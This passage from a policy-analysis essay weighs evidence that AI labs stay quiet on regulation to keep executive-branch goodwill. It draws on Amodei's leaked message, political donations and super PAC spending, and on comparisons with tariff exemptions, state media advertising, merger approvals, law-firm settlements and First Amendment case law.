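- It had supported AI regulation.
- It had told the truth about policy issues such as job losses.
- It had kept its limits on military use.

Only Amodei's points about regulation and job losses concern the kind of speech that labs supposedly withhold. Donations and praise are other ways to please a president, and the military limits were a contract term. Amodei didn't say how much each reason mattered, and he could only infer officials' motives. He also had an interest in telling his staff that Anthropic was suffering for its principles while OpenAI prospered through flattery. He wrote that he mainly wanted to stop OpenAI's employees from believing Altman's account.

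In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published on March 5, Amodei (2026) apologized for the message's tone and wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He didn't say which of the five reasons, if any, he no longer believed. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, described the message as true but badly timed.

Amodei's apology may be the best-documented case of a lab's leader softening a statement under pressure from the executive branch. He was still negotiating with the Pentagon, and Anthropic's investors were looking for a way to calm the dispute. The Information had already suggested that a full apology might be his best hope. But the pressure was open, and he gave up very little, announcing in the same statement that Anthropic would challenge the Pentagon's designation in court. This fits the weakest version of the bargain claim, in which companies avoid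 insulting officials but keep their policies. He may also have regretted the message itself, which called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch".

Altman appeared to answer him that day, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Fortune, 2026). But within days of OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said at a conference that the company was working to have the Pentagon's designation removed.

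### Lobbyists and officials

The June 2026 account of labs "walking on eggshells" comes from someone further from the decisions. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes the same Politico story as The Next Web, attributes it to an anonymous adviser who works with several labs. An adviser can see that clients are nervous but may not know what they decided to leave out of a speech. People who sell advice about Washington may also benefit when it looks dangerous.

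Paul Lekas, a trade group executive, asked for a formal process under his own name in the same story that described the labs as afraid to press the White House. He said the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework" and wanted Washington to write it into an order or a law. Any such fear didn't prevent the request, though it may have affected who made it.

Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, was the harshest critic Politico named. He called the administration's conduct "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Khan had no product waiting for release, so the bargain claim would predict that he could criticize the administration freely, but he also had a political reason to prefer Biden's approach.

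White House spokesperson Liz Huston answered by defending the president's record, citing fast permits for AI infrastructure and the order against state AI laws. She didn't ask the companies for anything, and spokespeople usually answer criticism by listing achievements, though someone who believes in the bargain could take her reply as a reminder of what the industry owes Trump.

In October 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks attacked Anthropic for supporting state regulation. He has repeatedly accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy that relies on fear-mongering. Sacks can't observe Anthropic's motives any better than Amodei can observe the administration's. But Sacks was probably sincere, since he had warned on his podcast in 2023, before he held any office, that leading labs would attempt regulatory capture.

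Whether or not Sacks is right about Anthropic, every lab could see from his posts that asking for regulation could anger a senior official. Amodei responded in a blog post, stressing his agreement with Vice President Vance about AI's benefits and harms. The month before, the White House had left him out of a dinner for technology leaders and a state visit to Britain. Nobody has established why, and Anthropic did not lose an approval because of either omission.

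After Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's models, an unnamed official told Politico that a company can't warn that its product "might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay out. If officials treat such warnings as a reason to restrict a model, a lab that talks less about danger may be trying to avoid regulation rather than earn a favor.

| Speaker | On the record? | Likely interest | What the statement supports |
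|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2025 | Yes | Anthropic's reputation for independence | Agreeing with officials could help a lab's business |
| Amodei, February 2026 | No; the message leaked | Keeping staff loyal and discrediting OpenAI | Officials resented Anthropic's policy views, among other things |
| Amodei, March 2026 | Yes | A settlement with the Pentagon | Pressure can change a company's tone |
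| Adviser to labs, June 2026 | No, and second-hand | Perhaps selling advice | Labs were afraid to press the White House |
| Huston, June 2026 | Yes | Defending the president | Officials present permits and preemption as help for the industry |
| Sacks, from October 2025 | Yes | Defending a policy he helped to write | Asking for regulation angers some officials |
| Brendan Steinhauser, June 2026 | Yes | Campaigning for AI regulation | Other technology companies do what the administration wants |

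Steinhauser, the safety advocate who later assessed the chip bills' chances, gave Kahn the broadest version of the claim, but he doesn't work at any of the companies he described. None of these people says they personally withheld a policy position to protect an approval.

### Gifts to the president

Political spending is easier to check than insiders' accounts. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in the fall of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a political committee that can accept donations of any size). NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* found in election filings that his largest earlier federal contribution was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton in 2016. The couple's gift was about a quarter of the $102 million MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War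 Chest* (2026).

The Brockmans' gift mattered less by the midterms, since it equals about 5% of the money MAGA Inc. had available that year. The group's post-election report to the Federal Election Commission, *FEC Form 3X* (2026), lists a balance of $304 million at the start of 2026, another $170 million raised by November 23, and $471 million spent. Kahn called Brockman the group's largest donor in June, but PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, which uses election filings, later put the operator of Crypto.com and Miriam Adelson at the top.

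In the November races with a result, only about 1% of the $41 million MAGA Inc. spent directly on general-election candidates went to the winning side. A donor hoping to choose the next Congress would have been disappointed, but any goodwill a donation could buy from the president would have come as soon as the payment went through.

Brockman told Wired in February 2026 that he cared most about making AI benefit everyone. Gizmodo summarized his aim as encouraging government support for AI at a time when AI was getting bad press. That explanation is equally consistent with his agreeing with Trump's AI policy and with his trying to buy goodwill.

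Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had put at least $276 million into helping Republicans since July 2026, according to reporting cited in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). That is about eleven times the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. Musk also owns rocket and car businesses that deal with the government, so AI policy is only one possible reason for his spending. The co-founder in Shultz's title is Tom Brown, who helped lead Anthropic's talks with the White House in June and had begun giving to Republican causes by October. Brown was personally making the kind of donations that Amodei's message had said Anthropic did not make, while the company kept asking for regulation.

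Companies and their executives also made cheaper gestures. Altman and Mark Zuckerberg each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, according to Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*. Meta and Nvidia donated to the president's new White House ballroom. Meta appointed Dana White, a Trump loyalist, to its board, and hired Dina Powell McCormick, a national security official from Trump's first term, to help lead its AI strategy. OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who had written the administration's AI Action Plan.

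Such hires are weak evidence, because companies recruit people who know the government no matter who is president. Anthropic hired several Biden officials before it began hiring Republicans. In March 2025 it moved its legal work away from two law firms that had settled with Trump, which was more likely to annoy him than to win his favor.

### Money for elections to Congress

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts spending by crypto groups at $170 million, more than twice as much. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few rich individuals had given over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and to groups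 that don't disclose their donors. That total is higher than the $79 million because it counts all donations, whether or not the groups had spent them on campaigns.

Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

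The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that AI and crypto super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with results.

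This spending is better evidence of attempted regulatory capture than of an unspoken bargain with the executive branch. Donors were openly trying to choose the legislators who would decide on preemption, which the president can't enact alone. Anthropic's money also supported a cause that the administration opposed, which a company staying silent to keep the administration's goodwill would be unlikely to do.

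Brockman's retreat from Leading the Future suggests that a lab also has to worry about what its own staff think. The group had announced a $50 million donation from the couple, but the second $25 million never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June he told OpenAI employees he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had declared that no outside political group spoke for it. The next month, some of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Steinhauser likewise thought Anthropic would alienate its employees if it gave in to the administration. Researchers are scarce and can leave, so their opinion affects v, the value of speaking out in the earlier model.

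Companies also spend heavily on ordinary lobbying. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying of all kinds, more than any other company in any industry, and that Nvidia's total rose sevenfold to $4.9 million. These companies clearly lobbied the government a great deal, but spending totals don't show which arguments they left out.

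### Money instead of silence

Officials can reward a donation more easily than a company's silence because they can see the donation's amount and date. A lab that can buy goodwill with money also doesn't have to give up any policy position. So if a donor's company stays silent and later gets an approval, its silence may have contributed nothing.

If companies can earn goodwill by donating instead of staying quiet, donors should speak more freely than companies that give nothing. Musk backed slower AI development in September while paying for Republican campaigns, and Brockman called for limits on AI in November. But Anthropic was more outspoken than either of their companies when Amodei was complaining that it hadn't donated. The labs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be strong evidence either way.

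Donors may also give to Trump because they like his AI policy, even if he can do nothing for their company. Center for American Progress Action's *How President Trump and His Administration Are Benefiting MAGA Inc. Super PAC Donors* charges that donors are getting contracts, pardons and favorable regulatory decisions. The group is partisan, and testing the charge would require comparing those donors with donors who got nothing and with companies that did well without giving.

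Meta faced a major federal antitrust case, and Trump had called Zuckerberg a criminal and threatened him with life in prison. Meta tried hard to win Trump over. Besides the gifts and appointments, Zuckerberg cut back Meta's content moderation in favor of notes written by users. Trump still didn't have the case dropped, which was what Meta most wanted.

The gifts could still have been worth making. If dropping a case would save a company $1 billion (an invented figure), a $1 million gift breaks even if it raises the chance of that by a tenth of a percentage point. Meta may also have gained less visible benefits. Kahn thinks flattery and donations have largely kept the big technology companies from becoming targets, and in May 2026 Zuckerberg was able to call the president to object to an AI order. Nobody knows what would have happened to Meta without these efforts. But money, appointments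 and a change to its products didn't get Meta out of one lawsuit, so a lab that offers only silence, which officials may not even notice, has less reason to expect a large favor.

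## Evidence from other industries that depend on discretionary approvals

Money didn't get Meta out of its antitrust case, but political donors did better than other companies in an earlier federal program. During Trump's first term, companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt particular Chinese products from new tariffs. As with chip licenses today, officials had wide discretion over decisions worth millions of dollars to each applicant. Researchers could match the decisions to individual companies, which they can't do for chip licenses because Commerce keeps the applications confidential.

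### Tariff exemptions

US tariffs on Chinese goods began in July 2018, and by September 2019 they covered almost all of the roughly $550 billion in annual imports from China. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,015 applications for exemptions, of which the Office of the US Trade Representative approved 1,022 (14.6%). The office's stated criteria included whether a tariff would significantly harm American interests and whether the company could buy a substitute outside China.

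The researchers compared these decisions with each company's campaign donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, relative to its size. The donations were made at least two years before the tariffs existed, so they weren't intended to win exemptions. A company that gave one standard deviation more than average to Republicans was 3.94 percentage points more likely to be approved, which would raise a typical applicant's chance from 14.6% to about 18.5%. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered the chance by 3.40 points, to about 11.2%. Spending more on lobbying raised the chance by 2.15 points.

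The penalty for giving to Democrats is the result most relevant to the bargain claim. Well-connected companies might do better because they explain their cases better, but a donation to the other party shouldn't make an application less persuasive. Judging by share prices, an approval was worth about $51 million to the median company. Since the average applicant filed about 19 requests, Fotak and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Democrats cost a company $34 million in expected value.

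The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption program for steel and aluminum tariffs. The program posted applications publicly and invited objections, and an inspector general oversaw it. Across 14,671 requests, donations and lobbying made no difference to the outcome. Oversight may be the reason, as the researchers argue. But Commerce approved almost 89% of these requests, so officials also had less need to choose between friends and opponents. Commerce also runs chip licensing, but the secrecy of that process makes it more like the program in which politics mattered.

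The study also found that companies won more exemptions if they hired lobbyists who had worked for the Trump administration or later joined it, but it found no such advantage for donors to Trump's inauguration. If the same holds now, Anthropic's Republican lobbyists may help it more than the $1 million inauguration gifts from Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg help their companies.

The findings come from a single administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that they were still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions that Biden's officials processed. They also measured who received favors but didn't measure what anyone said, so a company that had publicly attacked the tariffs but given nothing to either party would count as politically neutral.

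### State advertising and corruption coverage

Newspapers are useful evidence because researchers can measure both what the government pays them and what they print. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) covers the four main newspapers in Argentina from 1998 to 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each paper's daily front page covered corruption in the sitting national government, and the researchers compared the monthly totals with the government's spending on advertising in that paper.

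In months when a newspaper received one standard deviation more in government advertising, it gave 0.23 fewer front pages to scandals involving the government. This is a moderate drop, equal to 18% of a standard deviation in coverage. The pattern held within the same newspaper under the same president, so governments' choice to advertise in newspapers that share their politics doesn't fully explain it. The pattern disappeared for scandals that didn't involve the government.

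The study can't establish which side moved first, or whether either was responding to the other. For example, a scandal might sell more papers and attract private advertisers, who then crowd out government advertising. But in one unusually quick provincial case, the newspaper *Río Negro* covered a bribery scandal implicating the governor of Neuquén in December 2002, and the province began drastically cutting its advertising in the paper that same month. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this had violated the paper's free speech rights.

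A company that falls out of favor with officials may also lose private customers who want to avoid trouble with the same officials. Argentina's media secretary said in 2005 that *Noticias*, a magazine critical of the government, would get no state advertising because of a "political decision". After the magazine sued, its private advertising fell by half, its editor said, even though its circulation was growing. Anthropic's business customers had a similar worry after the Pentagon's sanctions.

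*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) found stronger evidence in Hungary. It compared advertising by state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, with advertising by private firms, which served as a guide to normal commercial choices. Until 2015, most right-wing media belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, a former roommate of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The two men fell out that February. The study used several changes in ownership and political connections to examine how advertising and coverage changed.

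| Event | State-owned firms' advertising | Private firms' advertising | Coverage of government corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right wins the 2010 election, after Simicska's group bought billboard companies | Share on those billboards rose from 30% to over 80% | Stayed below 30% | None, since billboards carry no news |
| Simicska's group acquires the tabloid *Metropol*, 2011 | Share of print advertising rose from 20% to 50% in a month | Stayed low | Not measured |
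| Simicska and Orbán fall out, 2015 | Share in Simicska's two dailies fell from 60% to 20% | Did not change | Rose by 1.25 percentage points of articles in his main daily |
| An Orbán ally's circle buys the news site Origo, 2016 | Share on Origo rose by 49 to 61 points relative to private firms | Did not rise | Fell by 1.65 points relative to its main rival |

The changes in coverage are large, given that the newspapers mentioned these scandals in only a few percent of their articles. After the break, Simicska's main daily gave corruption about 70% more space than a right-wing paper he didn't own. Shared ideology doesn't explain the billboards, because they have no editorial line to support.

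The 2015 break is close to an ideal test of an exchange, since the favors stopped and coverage became more critical. However, Simicska had insulted the prime minister in interviews, and several top journalists had left his paper for the state media. Either his anger or the new staff could have made the paper more critical without any change in what it hoped to gain. At Origo, the new owner may never have wanted to publish the stories the old one would have run.

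The published version of *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) uses a statistical model to separate owners' beliefs from the exchange of favors, and finds that both mattered. It also suggests that government advertising influences who owns newspapers by making them more profitable for friendly investors. Something similar could happen to AI labs, without any self-censorship, if companies whose leaders agree with the administration find it easier to grow.

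Payments of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. Telex's *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026) describes records of advertising by Orbán's office that the watchdog group Átlátszó obtained only after a lengthy freedom-of-information lawsuit, when Orbán was no longer prime minister.

A newspaper also gives up more than a lab does by keeping quiet. Readers buy newspapers partly for scandals, so a newspaper that hides one loses sales. Few of a lab's customers would notice if it stopped asking Congress for mandatory testing. In the earlier model, v is probably smaller for the lab, so a smaller favor could keep it quiet.

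### Merger approvals

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to approve mergers that transfer broadcast licenses. In 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, needed approval for its $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. Trump was suing CBS at the time over how *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount had called the lawsuit meritless, but in early July it settled for $16 million, mostly for Trump's future presidential library. The FCC voted 2 to 1 to approve the merger on July 24.

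The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, denied that the settlement had affected the review, and the dates alone can't prove him wrong. But Paramount had a reason to settle even if it only suspected a connection, because $16 million was 0.2% of the merger's value.

The settlement required a payment but didn't require silence. Skydance separately promised the FCC that it would appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. A newsroom may become more cautious if it knows a regulator expects such reviews, but nobody has measured whether this happened at CBS.

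Skydance also promised not to run diversity programs. Carr had publicly told companies seeking FCC approval to end such programs, and in May 2025 Verizon ended its own the day before the commission approved its $20 billion purchase of Frontier, another internet provider. A company that drops a policy because a regulator publicly asked it to is responding to an agency threat, in Wu's sense, rather than keeping an implicit bargain. These cases therefore show that the threat of delay can change a company's policies quickly, but not that companies guess what officials want and comply without being asked.

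The president's control over discretionary approvals has grown. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. An official who gains nothing from a company's silence may still reward the company for it to please a president who can fire them.

### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

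The best American evidence on self-censorship comes from law firms. In March and April 2025 Trump issued executive orders against firms that had investigated him, represented his opponents or taken on causes he disliked. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspended their lawyers' security clearances, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure requirement threatened to drive away the firms' clients. Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, told colleagues that an exodus of clients could have destroyed the firm.

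Paul Weiss settled first, and eight others followed. Four firms sued instead, and judges blocked the orders against all of them.

| | Nine firms that settled | Four firms that sued |
|---|---|---|
| What it cost | Nearly $1 billion in promised free legal work | Legal fees and the risk of losing clients |
| Executive orders | Trump withdrew the one against Paul Weiss; the others avoided one | Judges blocked all four; the government appealed |
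| Staff | Dozens of lawyers left | Jenner & Block hired a former US attorney from Paul Weiss |
| July 2026 | Justice Department subpoenas | Justice Department subpoenas |

The price of a settlement rose quickly. The ABA Journal reported that Paul Weiss promised $40 million in free legal work, the next three firms $100 million each, and four more $125 million each. The White House may have learned from the first settlements how much firms would pay to be left alone. The last four were also among the country's wealthiest firms, so they could afford more.

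Settling didn't protect the firms permanently. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed them in a dispute with the American Bar Association over how Trump's personal lawyer had negotiated the deals. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that some firms feared a new executive order if they resisted. A firm that has settled to avoid one order has shown that it will make concessions, and the president can still threaten it with another.

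Settling did not always make firms compliant, either. Within months, Milbank had joined a lawsuit against Trump's tariffs, and Skadden had sued the administration on behalf of a Mexican woman who had been denied a visa. The ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* cites reporting that some of the nine firms that settled kept taking the kinds of cases that had apparently made them targets.

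Most large law firms neither settled nor sued, and their behavior is the closest parallel to the claimed bargain. Reuters (2025) searched court records for Administrative Procedure Act lawsuits against the government. The 50 largest firms represented plaintiffs in almost 9% of 3,400 cases during Trump's first term, but in only about 3% of 865 in the first months of his second. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down When It Comes to Standing Up to Trump* (2025) cites a *Washington Post* count of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders. Large firms took part in 15% of them between January and mid-September 2025, compared with roughly 75% in the same months of 2017.

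These percentages exaggerate how much the large firms withdrew, because other lawyers filed far more cases than before. beSpacific's *Nation’s biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies* reports more than four times as many lawsuits against the orders as in 2017. With invented totals of 100 lawsuits in 2017 and 420 in 2025, large firms would have taken part in 75 the first time and 63 the second, a fall of only 16%. The Reuters figures work out to about 38 cases per six months in the first term and 26 in the first six months of the second, a fall of about a third.

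Individual firms provide clearer evidence. Goodwin Procter took part in 15 such lawsuits during Trump's first term, five of them in the opening months, but had joined none in his second term when Reuters checked in 2025. Reuters also found that 46 of the 50 largest firms had removed or changed references to diversity on their websites, and that 17 had cut contentious subjects, such as immigration, from descriptions of their free legal work. Some firms may have changed the diversity language because a federal agency was investigating hiring practices at 20 of them, a more direct threat than an order against a competitor.

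The most useful evidence is what law firms did in private. One large firm stopped putting its name on court filings against the administration but kept helping with research and briefs confidentially. At least three others agreed to help a Washington advocacy group on condition that it not disclose their work. The group's director had reviewed at least 1,000 agreements for free legal work and had never seen that condition. These firms hadn't changed their minds about the cases, and helping for free wasn't in their immediate commercial interest, so fear of retaliation is the best explanation for the secrecy. Nobody has comparable evidence of an AI lab privately supporting a safety rule that it was afraid to endorse in public.

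Some firms began backing away from clients almost as soon as Trump returned to office, before he had issued any of the orders, according to ProPublica. This fits the idea that companies can fall silent without a specific threat, though pressure from clients who supported Trump may also have contributed.

Strom (2026) reported in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* that Trump hadn't targeted another law firm in the year after the firms won in court. But many large firms were still avoiding cases against the administration, particularly on immigration. A court order protects only the firm that won it, so other firms still have to guess what would happen to them. Other AI labs may be in the same position after Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic.

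### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The law firms could challenge written orders. The law on informal pressure, where officials suppress speech without an order, comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable. Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting of NRA* explains that the commission had no power to punish anyone itself. The Court still found that it had unconstitutionally coerced the distributors, who knew it could recommend prosecution and received follow-up visits from police.

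In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. According to the complaint, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its legal violations if it cut ties with gun groups. This closely resembles an implicit bargain in which companies receive regulatory favors for reducing their support of someone else's speech, except that Vullo allegedly made the offer explicitly.

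The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may forcefully criticize a viewpoint, but they may not use state power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (quoted in JURIST, *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024). They also may not make a private company suppress it for them (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*).

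To separate persuasion from coercion, many lower courts consider four factors, which the Congressional Research Service discusses:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the listener
- whether the listener took the words as a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

Courts ask whether the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat to punish or suppress speech, and no single factor decides a case. The Reporters Committee, which advocates for journalists, writes that lower courts still struggle to apply these principles.

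Emil Michael's remark that export controls could keep labs in line shows how hard it can be to identify coercion. He named a consequence that other officials can impose, but his complaint was about conduct, so a lab that stopped speaking about regulation afterwards would struggle to show that he had coerced it.

A company that censors itself without any threat has an even weaker case. It has no letter, call or order to show a judge, and no official to name as the defendant. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), which concerned Army surveillance of civilians, the Supreme Court held that people can't sue just because a government program makes them afraid to speak. They must show a specific harm or the threat of one. A lab that wants to keep officials' goodwill would also have little reason to sue.

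The public loses information when a lab goes quiet, but it can't easily sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they couldn't show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals that affected them. Anyone trying to prove that federal officials had silenced a lab would face the same problem, since labs have their own reasons to say less.

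Officials are harder to beat in court when they don't state their reasons. Strom points out that Trump's orders against the law firms were easy to strike down because they openly cited the firms' clients and associations as the reason. Judges can sometimes see through a pretext. In March 2026, one quashed Justice Department subpoenas to the chair of the Federal Reserve after concluding that their real purpose was to punish him over interest rates. But that judge could draw on years of Trump's public statements, and a licensing officer who lets an application sit may leave no such record.

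Officials have even more protection when they make decisions about security clearances. In May 2026 a government lawyer told an appeals court that judges can't review the president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) had been less deferential, describing the cancellation of a whistleblower lawyer's clearance as retribution. If the NSA requires clearances for sensitive cryptography work, this dispute will matter to researchers at the labs.

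### What carries over to AI labs

Only some of this evidence is about speech. The tariff study measures who received favors, and the merger cases mostly involve payments and workplace policies. The newspaper studies and the counts of law firms' cases and website changes measure what organizations said or did in public. None of them follows a company that asked for regulation of its own product and then stopped.

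If labs respond to pressure about as much as Argentine newspapers did, the effect would be undetectable in their policy submissions. Di Tella and Franceschelli found a shift of less than a fifth of a standard deviation, using up to 480 monthly observations (four newspapers over ten years). About five frontier labs each send the government a few comparable documents a year, so ordinary changes in position would hide an effect of that size.

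Officials have more leverage over the labs because there are few enough of them that officials can follow and remember what each one says. A law firm could hope to be overlooked among dozens of others, but many firms went quiet anyway. In theory, a small group can resist together more easily. But when Kirkland & Ellis tried to organize the law firms under investigation for their hiring practices, only three joined it, and Trump announced settlements with all four on the same day. Labs that coordinate also risk antitrust claims like the lawsuit that followed their call for slower development.

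Labs have more bargaining power than law firms because the government needs what they make. Trump could bar a law firm from federal buildings without losing much that his administration relied on, whereas the NSA reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding the company. That need protects a lab only while its model is clearly better than the alternatives at something officials want, because for most purposes they can use another lab's model.

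Staff also limit what officials can get from a lab. In the year after its deal with Trump, Paul Weiss lost 224 associates, up from 128 the year before, and total lawyer departures rose by 70%. The deal wasn't the only possible reason, since Karp also resigned as chairman in February 2026 over his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. But AI researchers are scarcer than young lawyers, and many joined their companies because they worry about the technology, so a settlement that staff dislike should be even riskier for a lab.

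Fear of losing employees protects against concessions only to the extent that employees find out about them. Paul Weiss's lawyers could read about the firm's deal in the newspaper, but an AI lab's researchers may never learn that its policy team cut a paragraph from a submission. That fear should therefore prevent public concessions more reliably than quiet omissions.

Because AI safety is technical, officials can't judge the newest models without the labs' help, so they have reason to keep the labs talking to them. But they can get that information in private, as the NSA does when it examines unreleased models, and still prefer that the labs say less in public. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if the labs did, because a reader can't tell that a lab has left a danger out of its testimony without already knowing about the danger. Newspaper coverage is easier to check, since anyone can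 measure how much of the front page a scandal gets.
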